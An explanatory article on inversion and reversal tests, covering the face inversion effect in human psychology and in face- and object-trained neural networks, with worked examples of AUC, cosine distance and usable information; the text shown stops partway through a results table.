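# Inversion and reversal tests of pattern matching in neural networks

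## What are inversion and reversal tests?

Inversion and reversal tests measure how well a person or a neural network copes with familiar material in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as an upside-down photograph or a sentence with its letters in reverse order. The best-known example is face recognition. When a photograph of a familiar person is upside down, most people can still tell that it shows a face, but they have much more trouble recognizing whose it is. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, tested memory for faces and for other things that people usually see only one way up. All of them tended to be harder to remember upside down, but the effect was disproportionately large for faces.

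A neural network is a program that computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit many examples. How a network responds to an upside-down photograph depends on what it has learned to do. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found a disproportionate drop in accuracy for upside-down faces in networks trained to recognise faces, but not in networks trained to classify objects.

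This research uses several kinds of network. Most of the face experiments use convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position of an image and pass the results to further layers. A layer near the output produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. Similar inputs have embeddings that are close together, so an experimenter can measure the distance between the embeddings of two photographs to test whether the network treats them as the same person. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, rather than as a sequence of letters. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text.

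### Inversion, reflection and reversal

Inversion means rotating an image by 180 degrees in its plane. Up becomes down and left becomes right, but distances, colours and brightnesses stay the same. Mirror reflection flips the image about an axis. It also preserves distances and colours, but it changes handedness, so a picture of a right hand becomes a picture of a left hand, which rotation in the plane cannot do. For example, the letter b becomes a q when rotated by 180 degrees, a d when flipped left to right, and a p when flipped top to bottom.

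The difference between a top-to-bottom flip and a 180-degree turn is easy to miss with faces, because the left and right sides of a face are roughly the same, and the two operations give identical results for a perfectly symmetrical picture. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, a study of a network deprived of experience with faces, used vertical flips of upright faces as its inverted faces. This hardly matters for a symmetrical face, but it would matter a good deal for a page of print, because a reader can undo an inversion by turning the page around but can't undo mirror writing that way.

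Contrast reversal swaps light and dark, as in a photographic negative. Outlines stay where they were, but the bright side of each edge becomes the dark side.

Reversing a sequence means presenting its items in the opposite order, and the experimenter has to choose what the items are. "Dog bites man" reversed letter by letter is "nam setib god". Reversed word by word, it is "man bites dog", a grammatical sentence about a different event. Playing a film backwards changes the order of the frames but not the frames themselves. A recording played backwards has the same total energy at each pitch, but a piano note swells and stops abruptly instead of starting sharply and fading.

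### Why an exact reversal loses no information

Each of these operations, done exactly, restores the original when applied twice. This holds for rotating a picture by 180 degrees, swapping light and dark, and reversing a sentence. The rotation moves pixel values without changing them. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, the value at row 1, column 1 moves to row 224, column 224. So a perfect reader who knew that the picture was upside down could restore the original and answer as well as before.

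Information theory has a compact way of putting this. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let A be the photograph, B the name of the person in it, and G any operation that one can undo. Then, as *Margin Maximization as Lossless Maximal Compression* (2020) sets out among its preliminaries,

I(G(A); B) = I(A; B).

A set of upside-down photographs carries exactly as much information about the names as the upright set did.

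To identify what a picture shows, a reader sometimes needs to know whether it is upside down. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a reader who does not know whether the card has been turned cannot tell which digit the writer meant. Most photographs contain clues to their orientation. For example, a face with its chin on top is almost certainly upside down. Digits, arrows and letters such as b and q often have no such clues, so an experimenter who includes them has to decide which answer counts as correct.

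The transformation must also be exact. A turn by 30 degrees is not, because the new grid points fall between the old ones, so the software has to blend neighbouring values, and the corners of the picture stick out of the frame. Cropping and shrinking also discard detail. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a paper about interstellar gas clouds, states the general rule that transformations which are not one-to-one lose information. Its example is summing the light across a whole spectral line, which keeps the total brightness but loses the line's shape. Averaging four pixels into one loses detail in the same way. Careful experimenters therefore crop and scale the upright and inverted pictures identically, so that neither starts with less detail.

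### A three-pixel example

None of this guarantees that a given network will do as well on the reversed input. To see why, take an image of three pixels in a row and a classifier with three weights. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the products; a positive total means "yes" and a negative total means "no". Let the weights be (1, 0, −1) and the pixels (1, 0, 2). The score is

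(1 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (−1 × 2) = −1, which means "no".

Reverse the pixels to (2, 0, 1) and the score is

(1 × 2) + (0 × 0) + (−1 × 1) = +1, which means "yes".

A reversed input contains the same three numbers, and their order is easy to restore, but the classifier has no step that does so. In effect, it checks whether the left end is brighter than the right. Reversal swaps the ends, so the classifier's answer flips for every input whose ends differ.

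Reversing the weights as well, to (−1, 0, 1), returns the reversed image's score to −1. A classifier trained on reversed images from the start could therefore do exactly as well as the original classifier did on the original images. Reversed images are a problem only because the original classifier's weights are already fixed when it receives them.

Weights of (1, 0, 1) would avoid it, since they give a score of 3 for both (1, 0, 2) and its reverse, (2, 0, 1). This property is called invariance, which means that the output stays the same when the input is transformed. A related property, equivariance, means that the output changes in a predictable way when the input is transformed. A classifier with these invariant weights can't tell (1, 0, 2) from (2, 0, 1), which is a problem if one represents a 6 and the other a 9.

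Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a theory around this gap between what an input contains and what a particular reader can get out of it. Their example is an encrypted message. Given unlimited computation and the public key, one can work out the plain text from the encrypted text and the other way round, so the two have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. In practice the plain text is useful and the encrypted text is close to useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set V of predictors, the ones available to the reader:

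I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. The penalty is larger when the predictor gives less probability to the true answer. H_V(Y | ∅) is the smallest average penalty when the predictor does not have X. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which reversal cannot change. Reversal also has no effect if V contains every possible weighting of the three pixels, because V then includes the reverse of each weighting. But if V contains only a single trained classifier, with the option of ignoring the input, reversing the pixels may reduce the usable information to zero. A trained network is much closer to this last case.

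Retraining removes the difference completely for three pixels, but it may not for sequences that a network predicts piece by piece. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the starting and final states of a row of cells that a simple fixed rule updates eight times. Networks that had to predict the final state from the starting state reached the theoretical limit. Those that had to predict the starting state from the final state fell short of it, even though the pair of states holds the same total information in either order. Order can therefore affect what a network can learn, as well as how it handles a reversed input after training.

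### Measuring the cost

The basic measure is a subtraction:

inversion cost = performance on the familiar form − performance on the inverted or reversed form.

Performance can be measured as the percentage of correct answers, but experiments with face networks often use another measure. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) ran 3,506 pairs of photographs through their networks, both upright and upside down. Some pairs showed the same person and others showed two different people. For each pair, they measured the distance between the two embeddings. They then used these distances to compute the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair lies closer together than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In networks trained on at least 10,000 images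 of upright faces, inversion lowered the AUC by 0.18 on average. Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, also applied the method to birds and inanimate objects, using 1,500 pairs from the same class and 1,500 from different classes.

A raw difference is awkward for comparing systems of unequal skill, because a network that barely beats guessing on upright pictures has little left to lose. Guy and colleagues therefore also report a normalised cost:

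normalised inversion cost = (upright − inverted) / upright.

Suppose inversion lowers a strong network's score from 0.90 to 0.60 and a weak network's from 0.60 to 0.50, which is chance level. The raw drops are 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each by the upright score gives normalised drops of about 0.33 and 0.17, which narrows the gap but ignores chance level. The weak network has lost all of its above-chance performance, yet its normalised drop is only half that of the strong network.

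Neither formula shows whether faces are a special case. A network might do worse on anything upside down. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, accordingly define the face inversion effect by comparison, as a loss for faces out of proportion to the loss for other objects. That calls for a difference of differences:

(upright faces − inverted faces) − (upright objects − inverted objects).

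Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, report inversion effects for five networks that were trained to classify objects and then had only their final layer retrained to sort pictures into faces and objects. In VGG11, inversion lowered performance by 8.1 percentage points for faces and raised it by 0.8 points for objects, so the difference of differences is 8.1 − (−0.8) = 8.9 points.

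A network can show a larger difference between its face and object losses even when inversion does less harm to its handling of faces. VGG13 lost 5.9 points on faces and nothing on objects, a difference of 5.9. VGG16 lost only 5.0 points on faces but gained 1.9 on objects, so its difference was 6.9. That gain was small enough to be chance. All these figures concern telling that a picture shows a face, which is easier than telling whose face it is.

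### What the tests are meant to show

Researchers test networks on inverted and reversed inputs because they suspect that some rely on shallow pattern matching, which means using features that predict the answer in familiar inputs but fail when the same content takes another form. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a similar idea, the shortcut, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the locations. A convolutional network could not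 have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures, researchers cannot use scores to distinguish these rules from one based on shape. To tell the rules apart, they have to change something that one rule depends on and another does not.

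The test result depends on which change the experimenter makes. If the pictures are mirrored left to right, a rule that uses only location gets every one wrong, because a star at the top right moves to the top left, where the moons were. If the pictures are rotated by 180 degrees, the same rule gets every one right, because a star at the top right moves to the bottom left, where stars also appear. A rule that counts white pixels gives the same answers after either change, because neither alters the count.

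When a system answers correctly on an upright input but wrongly on the inverted one, researchers hope to infer that its correct answers depended on features tied to the familiar arrangement, not on the content that the two versions share. The inference relies on inversion preserving all the information in the input and leaving the correct answer the same. By the same reasoning, success on the inverted input is evidence that the system's answers depend on something that inversion does not change.

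## Why do people struggle with upside-down faces?

Psychologists agree that turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise, but they disagree about why. Some argue that people normally take in a face as a whole and can't do this when it is inverted. Others attribute the effect to practice, since almost everyone spends years telling upright faces apart. A third view is that people process upside-down faces in the same way as upright ones, only less efficiently. The dispute goes back to experiments Yin published in 1969.

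### Yin's experiments

Yin showed 26 students a series of 40 pictures, each for three seconds. The students then saw 24 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one new one, and picked the one they had seen. The pictures were photographs of men's faces and of houses, silhouettes of aeroplanes, and cartoons of a stick figure in various postures. Every student did the task with upright pictures and again with inverted ones. For each kind of picture there were 12 pairs in each orientation, so a student who guessed would make about six errors.

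| Kind of picture | Mean errors, upright | Mean errors, inverted | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 | 3.46 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 | 1.19 |
| Stick figures | 2.35 | 3.27 | 0.92 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 | 0.20 |

Accuracy for faces fell from 93% upright to 64% upside down, which took them from the easiest pictures to remember to the hardest. Houses and stick figures also became harder to remember upside down. People usually see all three the right way up, so unfamiliarity with the orientation could explain some loss for each, but it doesn't explain why the loss for faces was about three times the loss for houses.

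Yin also considered a simpler explanation, that inversion does most harm to whatever is easiest upright. To test it, he ran another experiment with 23 students, using nine pairs of line drawings of faces and nine pairs of drawings of faceless figures in period costume. The costumes were easier than the faces when upright (0.48 errors against 1.35), but inversion added only 0.30 errors for costumes and 1.34 for faces. Scores on upright costumes were so close to perfect that part of the loss may have been hidden, but the hidden part would have to be large to close that gap. The drawings had no light or shadow, so odd-looking shading can't be the whole explanation either.

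In both of these experiments the students studied and recognised each picture in the same orientation, and the old picture in each pair was an exact copy of the one they had studied, so they didn't need to rotate anything in their heads. The trouble must start when people first look at an inverted face and try to memorise it. Another experiment, which changed the orientation between study and test, fits this explanation. Students made 3.81 errors out of 12 when they studied faces upright and saw them inverted at the test. When they studied faces inverted and saw them upright at the test, they made 5.14 errors, which is close to guessing.

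Yin also asked his volunteers how they had tried to remember the pictures. For most kinds of picture they looked for a distinguishing feature, but for faces they mostly tried to form a general impression. None of them reported being able to do that with an inverted face.

### Holistic processing

Later psychologists developed this difference in strategy into a theory of holistic processing, which means perceiving a face as a whole instead of as a set of separate features. Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, define a holistic representation as one without an internal part structure. On this account, people remember a house as a door, some windows and a roof, but they store very little about a face's nose as a separate object.

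In one study, people learned the names of drawn faces and houses. Some questions then showed a part on its own ("Which is Joe's nose?"), while others asked people to choose between two complete faces that differed only in the nose. Showing a part on its own hurt recognition more for faces than for houses, and more for upright faces than for inverted or scrambled ones, which contain the same parts.

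Another standard test joins the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. When the halves line up, people find it harder to judge either half separately, as if the two had fused into a new face. In their review *Can generic expertise explain special processing for faces?*, McKone, Kanwisher and Duchaine (2007) report that this composite effect is strong for upright faces and absent for inverted ones.

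These results show that holistic processing weakens when a face is upside down, but not that this makes the face harder to recognise. Farah, Tanaka and Drain (1995) tested whether it does in *What Causes the Face Inversion Effect?* by changing how people learned the material. In one experiment, people learned patterns of random dots. Half of the patterns had groups of dots in distinctive colours, which encouraged people to see them as made of parts, and the other half were all black. At the test, every pattern was black. Inversion harmed recognition only of the patterns people had learned in black. In the second experiment, people studied some faces whole and others with the features laid out separately, and then tried to recognise all of them as whole faces. Inversion harmed recognition only of the faces they had studied whole.

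This is the best evidence for the holistic explanation, because the researchers could remove the inversion effect without changing the faces in the test. It also shows that the effect occurs with dots as well as faces, if people see the dots as a single pattern.

Inversion probably doesn't eliminate holistic processing entirely. In *What Is "Special" About Face Perception?*, Farah, Wilson and colleagues (1998) briefly showed 24 students two faces side by side, then named a feature, such as the nose, and asked whether it was the same in both faces. The students did better when the other features pointed to the same answer as the named one, which suggests that they couldn't judge the named feature separately from the rest. With upright faces, accuracy was 74.6% when the other features agreed and 61.8% when they conflicted. With inverted faces, it was 66.6% and 62.2%. Inversion therefore reduced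 the influence of the other features from about 13 percentage points to about 4, but the remaining effect was on the edge of statistical significance. Murphy, Gray and Cook, in *Inverted faces benefit from whole-face processing*, go further and conclude from experiments with faces seen through apertures that people still gain from seeing the whole of an inverted face.

### Expertise

The holistic explanation doesn't explain why people process faces in this way, but houses much less so. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, proposed that the reason is expertise. They distinguished first-order relations, which are the arrangement of an object's parts, such as the distance between a rock and a tree in a landscape, from second-order relations, which are the ways an object departs from a layout shared by all members of its category. All faces have two eyes above a nose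 above a mouth, so people must tell them apart by their departures from that layout. Diamond and Carey suggested that people need a great deal of practice to use these small departures, and that inversion makes them especially hard to use.

They first showed that sensitivity to spatial arrangement was not enough to explain the large effect of inversion on faces. Sixteen students tried to remember faces and landscapes, and many of the landscapes differed mainly in the arrangement of similar elements. Inversion lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points for faces but only 9 for landscapes, which have no common layout.

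To test their proposal properly, Diamond and Carey needed people who could tell apart the members of some other category that does have one. They recruited dog-show judges, breeders and other enthusiasts, and compared their memory for photographs of dogs with that of students. They first tested 16 experts with Irish setters, Scottish terriers and poodles. Turning the photographs upside down impaired experts' recognition slightly more than novices', but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the experts knew no more than one of the three breeds well, so Diamond and Carey tried again with 16 experts on sporting dogs, using only Irish setters and cocker spaniels. The table gives the percentage of dogs that each group recognised. Other novices, who studied fewer dogs at a time, also did little or no worse when the photographs were upside down.

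| Breeds and group | Upright | Inverted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three breeds, experts | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| Three breeds, novices | 73 | 65 | 8 |
| Sporting dogs, experts | 81 | 59 | 22 |
| Sporting dogs, novices | 73 | 71 | 2 |

Turning the pictures upside down reduced the sporting-dog experts' accuracy on dogs almost as much as it reduced the accuracy of people in the experiment on faces, which fell from 88% to 65%. For years this was the main evidence that faces are not unique.

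The experts' loss was 20 points larger than the novices', but only 8 of those points came from remembering upright dogs better, and that advantage was not statistically significant. The other 12 came from remembering inverted dogs worse. Diamond and Carey blamed the experts' age. The experts were 64 on average, and they also did worse than the students on faces. If age lowered all of their scores, it would have hidden some of their advantage with upright dogs. Their explanation is plausible, but a comparison with novices of the same age would have been much more convincing.

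About twenty years later, Robbins and McKone tested dog experts again in *No face-like processing for objects-of-expertise in three behavioural tasks* and found neither a face-like inversion effect nor a composite effect for dogs. McKone and colleagues suspect that the original experts already knew some of the dogs in the photographs, which would have made the upright pictures easier for them. The photographs, from the archives of the American Kennel Club, did show champions.

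The replication also has problems. Its experts specialised in British-type Labradors, but 38 of the 60 pictures showed the visibly different American type, as Campbell and Tanaka (2018) point out in *Inversion Impairs Expert Budgerigar Identity Recognition*. They instead tested eight breeders of show budgerigars, who have to recognise individual birds as people recognise individual faces, and compared them with eight novices of similar age. Each person saw a bird and then, two seconds later, a picture from a different angle, and judged whether it was the same bird. The score, d′, measures how well someone can tell "same" from "different", and zero means guessing. Inversion lowered the experts' score from 1.25 to 0.57, while the novices' score went from 0.38 to 0.48.

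This is weaker support for the expertise explanation than it may seem. The novices could barely tell upright birds apart, so inversion could not lower their performance much. The experts' performance also dropped more for faces (1.08) than for birds (0.68). That difference was not statistically significant, but with eight people, only a large one would have been. The test of the full prediction, that experts and novices would differ more on birds than on faces, was not significant either.

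Evidence from brain damage is harder to reconcile with the idea that experts use the same process to recognise faces and other things. McKone and colleagues describe a man who acquired a flock of sheep after losing the ability to recognise faces, and who learned to tell the sheep apart as well as people with similar experience could. They also describe a farmer who could no longer recognise his cows but could still recognise faces. If both abilities relied on the same process, damage to it should have impaired both.

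Practice at recognising things in one orientation can produce an inversion effect. In *Inverting houses and textures*, Husk, Bennett and Sekuler trained people for five days to identify either houses or abstract textures. Inversion had no effect before the training and a clear one afterwards, which was larger for textures than for houses. The researchers concluded that the size of an inversion effect is not a reliable sign of a process specific to faces. Rossion and Curran (2010) found no face-like effect in car experts' accuracy, but the extra time the experts needed for inverted cars grew with their expertise. Researchers still dispute whether practice alone can produce an effect as large as the one for faces, and of the same kind.

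### The same process, less efficiently

It is possible that nothing changes in kind when a face is upside down. Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004), in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*, looked for the parts of the picture that people actually use. In each trial a person saw one of two faces, A or B, for half a second behind random visual noise, and then said which it was. The noise sometimes happened to make A look more like B, or the reverse. By averaging the noise over 10,000 trials, the researchers could work out where in the picture it swayed the answers:

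C = (N_AA + N_BA) − (N_AB + N_BB).

N_AB is the average noise in trials where the face was A and the answer was B, and the other terms follow the same pattern. C is therefore the noise that went with the answer "A" minus the noise that went with the answer "B". Where C is close to zero, brightness at that point made no difference to people's answers.

People needed 53% more contrast to identify inverted faces as accurately as upright ones, but they relied on the same part of the image for both. About three quarters of the pixels that influenced their answers lay around the eyes and eyebrows, a region that made up only an eighth of the image. People used those pixels less effectively when the face was inverted. Sekuler and colleagues compared each person's classification image (C) with that of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the difference between the two faces people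 had to tell apart. The correlation was on average 1.72 times higher for upright faces.

This shows that people can have a clear inversion effect while using the same local features in both orientations. The result may not extend to ordinary face recognition, because the volunteers saw only two faces in each condition, thousands of times over, and the faces differed most around the eyes, so there was little reason to use anything else. Sekuler and colleagues leave open whether their approach can explain the composite effect, or the Thatcher illusion, in which people fail to notice that the eyes and mouth of an inverted face have the wrong orientation. Rossion (2008), in *Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception*, replied that their method does not rule out a qualitative change in how people perceive faces. He argues that inversion most impairs the perception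 of distances between features because people have to see several features at once to judge those distances.

The two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest. If people normally combine information from across a face but can do so only weakly when it is inverted, they will be less efficient with inverted faces in most tasks, and a task that needs only the eyes won't show why.

### How the effect changes in childhood

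The inversion effect often grows during childhood, mainly because children get better at recognising upright faces while their performance on inverted faces changes less. Suppose a child recognises 70% of upright faces and 60% of inverted ones at age six, then 85% and 64% at age ten. The gap has grown from 10 points to 21, although the child is now better at both.

Later studies did not support early evidence for the expertise explanation, which suggested that children need about ten years of experience to process faces as adults do. McKone and colleagues list studies that found inversion, composite and part–whole effects in children as young as four. The psychologist Mondloch concludes that holistic processing appears to be mature by the age of six and so can't account for later changes. Those changes could instead come from better memory or finer discrimination of features and spacing.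 Some may also be an effect of the test, if young children score near chance even on upright faces.

McKone and colleagues see the early start as evidence against the expertise explanation. If four years of seeing faces are enough for holistic processing, ten or twenty years of judging dogs should be plenty. But the timing of the experience may matter a good deal. McKone and colleagues cite people who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes and had them removed at two to six months of age. These people showed no composite effect when tested between the ages of 9 and 23, despite years of seeing faces. A dog judge who starts as an adult might be in a similar position. Holistic processing would then require early experience, which later practice could not fully replace.

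### Photographic negatives

Contrast reversal can make even an upright face hard to recognise. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, it turns a dark pixel of 40 into a bright one of 215. Webb (2021) reports in the review *Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* that contrast reversal often harms recognition about as much as inversion does, and that the two together do more harm than either alone.

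The usual explanation is that people rely on shading and skin tone as well as outlines. Shading helps show the shape of a nose or a cheek, but in a negative the parts that should be in shadow are bright. A negative also makes pale skin dark and dark hair pale. It therefore disrupts cues to a face's surface and three-dimensional shape while leaving its general layout intact.

Orientation is only one of the familiar properties that people depend on to recognize faces. Combining inversion with contrast reversal does more harm than either change alone, which suggests that they disrupt at least partly different things. This fits Yin's finding that inversion harms recognition even of line drawings without shading. Webb notes that it is unclear whether contrast reversal is especially harmful for faces or also harms recognition of other objects. Although contrast-reversed (negative) faces are harder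 to identify, people in some experiments detected them sooner or judged them to have more contrast.

### Recognising individuals

How much people depend on the familiar form also varies with the task. In their last experiment, Diamond and Carey gave 19 students a word or phrase, such as "mustache" or "chimney", and then a photograph of a face, a house or a landscape. The students had to say as quickly as possible whether the picture contained that feature. Inversion slowed them by about the same amount for all three kinds of picture. The extra difficulty with faces disappeared because the students did not have to identify whose face it was.

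People also depend on seeing things in their familiar form, most strongly when they must tell apart members of one category that share the same layout. If a network is worse at identifying faces when they are upside down, that is therefore not by itself a sign that it recognises faces in a shallower way than people do.

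## Do face-recognition networks struggle with upside-down faces too?

Networks trained to identify people do much worse when the photographs are upside down. Networks trained to recognise types of objects usually have no more trouble with inverted faces than with other inverted objects. This contrast interests psychologists because they can't control which faces a child sees while growing up, but they can choose every picture a network learns from.

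### How researchers test a network

Most of the tests compare the embeddings of pairs of photographs. Guy and colleagues, for example, aligned the faces with software and then took each embedding from the network's second-to-last layer. The final layer would not have been useful because it only gives probabilities for people in the training set, and the test photographs showed other people.

They measured how far apart two embeddings were with the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

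distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The dot product a · b is the sum of each number in a times the matching number in b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0.6, 0.8), both lengths are 1 and a · b is 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

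The experimenter needs a threshold to turn a distance into a decision. Pairs below it count as the same person and pairs above it as different people. The AUC needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the distances. Suppose two same-person pairs have distances of 0.2 and 0.5, and two different-person pairs have distances of 0.4 and 0.8. The same-person pair has the smaller distance in three of the four possible comparisons with a different-person pair, and the exception is 0.5 against 0.4. The AUC is therefore 0.75.

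The experimenter then turns both photographs in every pair upside down and calculates the AUC again. If inversion shrinks all four distances to a quarter of their size (0.05, 0.125, 0.1 and 0.2), their order doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.75. But a threshold of 0.3, which was right for three of the four upright pairs, now classifies every pair as the same person and is right for only two. A drop in AUC therefore means that the network has become worse at telling people apart, and a face-recognition system with a fixed threshold could lose more accuracy than the AUC indicates.

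Some researchers instead use a naming test, in which the network learns to name certain people from upright photographs and then has to name them from inverted ones. This is harder than comparing two inverted photographs, because the network has to match each inverted face to what it learned from upright ones.

### Which networks show the effect

Dobs and colleagues tested whether their object-trained networks lacked a face inversion effect because they had seen too few faces. They trained networks both to recognise objects and to detect faces, with as much experience of faces as the face-recognition networks had. These networks didn't show the effect either, so the effect depended on practice at telling faces apart, not just on seeing many of them. Guy and colleagues mention a similar finding in people, who don't get better at recognising faces of another age group just by seeing them.

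The effect isn't limited to faces. Dobs and colleagues trained a network to tell cars apart, and it did worse when the cars were upside down. When they trained networks only on inverted faces, those networks did better with inverted faces than with upright ones.

The result of that last experiment was to be expected, because an ordinary convolutional network has no built-in preference for upright pictures. Turning every filter in a trained network upside down and rearranging the later weights to match would produce a network that handles inverted faces as well as the original handles upright ones. A network that starts with random weights should therefore learn from inverted faces as easily as from upright ones. The experiment is still useful as a check that the inversion effect comes from the training pictures and not from an overlooked feature of the design.

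Tian and colleagues compared the influence of design and training more directly. They tested two designs, the eight-layer AlexNet and the sixteen-layer VGG-16, each in a version trained on objects and a version trained on faces. The face-trained VGG-16, known as VGG-Face, had learned to identify 2,622 people. The researchers retrained only the final layer of each network, using upright photographs, to identify 30 new people and 30 individual cups. They then tested the networks on other photographs of the same people and cups, both upright and inverted.

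Both face-trained networks lost more accuracy on inverted faces than on inverted cups. The object-trained networks also lost accuracy on inverted pictures, but not disproportionately on faces. The effect therefore depended on the networks' training, not their design. In a check before the main test, all four networks identified roughly two thirds of the pictures, compared with less than 2% expected from guessing. So the absence of the effect in the object-trained networks can't be explained by their having learned nothing about the faces.

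These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhao and colleagues, whose object-trained networks were worse at detecting faces when they were upside down. Tian and colleagues' object-trained AlexNet classed 99.7% of inverted faces as one of the 30 people and not as a cup. The results may differ because cups are particularly easy to tell from faces. The claim that object-trained networks show no face inversion effect is safer for identifying people than for detecting faces.

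### What happens to an inverted face inside the network

VGG-Face classified 83% of inverted faces as cups, but it never classified an upright face as a cup.

To find out why, Tian and colleagues examined the network's internal responses. For each person and each cup, they averaged the responses to 50 upright photographs and, separately, to the same photographs inverted. They then calculated the correlations between these averages, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation. The table shows the correlations in the network's last three layers.

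| What they compared | Third from last | Second from last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright faces with each other | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Inverted faces with each other | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Cups with each other | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Inverted faces with upright faces | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Inverted faces with cups | 0.66 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Upright faces with cups | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.68 |

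In the first two of these layers, upright faces of different people produced quite different patterns, but inverted faces all produced nearly the same one. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches*, a 2016 study, found something similar in an older kind of model. The model's specialised face layer represented inverted faces as more alike than upright ones, but an earlier layer did not.

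Tian and colleagues also see the correlations as support for an old idea that people use specialised machinery to process upright faces and general object machinery to process inverted ones. Brain scans have not settled the question, partly because the regions that respond most to faces and to objects influence each other. VGG-Face was trained only on faces, so the researchers could study a face system without an object system.

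The argument is weakened by the fact that VGG-Face had never had to recognise a cup before the researchers retrained its last layer, so it had no special way to represent objects. Cups and inverted faces may have produced similar patterns only because neither contained much that the network's face filters could pick up. In that case, the finding supports the weaker claim that the network does not represent inverted faces as upright faces, rather than the stronger claim that it represents them as objects. The stronger claim also fits poorly with the results from the last layer, where the patterns for inverted faces were slightly more like those for upright faces than those for cups, even though this layer classed most inverted faces as cups.

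Two short conference abstracts report that inversion harms ordinary networks more than it harms people. *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect* says that a standard network did little better than chance on inverted faces, and *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces* describes such a network as "overly disrupted" by inversion.

Both studies suggest that the difference is related to how the brain lays out an image. In the first visual area of the cortex, V1, the image is stretched and bent so that rotating a picture roughly amounts to sliding it up or down. A convolutional network can handle sliding because it applies the same filters everywhere. But the map in V1 has edges, so when a face turns upside down, some features slide off the top and reappear at the bottom, which changes their arrangement. A network trained on pictures bent in this way still recognised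 half of the familiar faces when they were upside down. Inversion reduced performance much less when the network only had to name kinds of object, but it did impair a version trained as a dog expert.

### Individual birds

In people, it is hard to separate practice with a category from the kind of recognition it calls for. Most of us have seen far more faces than birds, and we also identify faces as individuals but birds, if at all, by species. To separate these two factors, Yovel and colleagues took a VGG-16 network that could recognise 500 kinds of inanimate object and retrained all of its layers for different tasks. In one group, each network learned 260 kinds of object, 260 species of bird or 260 people. In another, each network learned 30 classes from 100 pictures of each, and one of these networks learned to recognise 30 individual birds.

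Inversion reduced each network's performance only on the category it had learned. Among the networks with 260 classes, the drop was much larger for faces than for objects or bird species. Among those with 30 classes, the drop for individual birds was also large, and not significantly different from the drop for faces. This suggests that inversion causes a large drop when a network has to tell individuals apart, whether people or birds.

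Yovel and colleagues calculated these drops in performance by testing the same network on 30 batches of picture pairs. Their statistics show that each network has a reliable drop, but give little indication of how much it would vary if the network were trained again. The lack of a drop outside each network's own category may also be partly a floor effect, since a network trained on faces may be so poor at telling upright birds apart that inverting them can't make it much worse.

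During the retraining, the researchers also tilted the pictures at random by up to 40 degrees, but this didn't prevent a large drop in performance at 180 degrees.

The result matters for the dispute over dog judges and budgerigar breeders. Both sides had assumed that if experts show as large an inversion effect for dogs or birds as for faces, the same process must be responsible for both. The networks are a counterexample. The face and bird networks were separate programs, each specialised for its own category, yet their inversion effects were about the same size.

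Yovel and colleagues correctly say that their findings are consistent with separate specialised systems in people, but they trained separate networks for faces and birds, so they could hardly have found anything else. To test whether faces and birds would come to share the same machinery, they would have had to train one network to identify both.

### How the cost grows with experience

Guy and colleagues tested how much training a network needs before the effect appears, which none of the experiments above measured. They trained 1,224 VGG-16 networks on upright photographs of White adults, using between 2 and 1,000 people and between 1 and 300 photographs of each person. For every combination with 100 people or fewer, they trained 30 networks on different selections of photographs. For combinations with more people, where the selection should matter less, they trained one network each.

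They then tested the networks on pairs of White adults who were not in the training set, and on pairs of Asian faces. The table shows how much AUC fell on average when the faces were upside down. It omits the five networks trained on 100,000 photographs or more, which the researchers excluded because there were so few.

| Training photographs | Networks | Cost for White faces | Cost for Asian faces |
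|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 60 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
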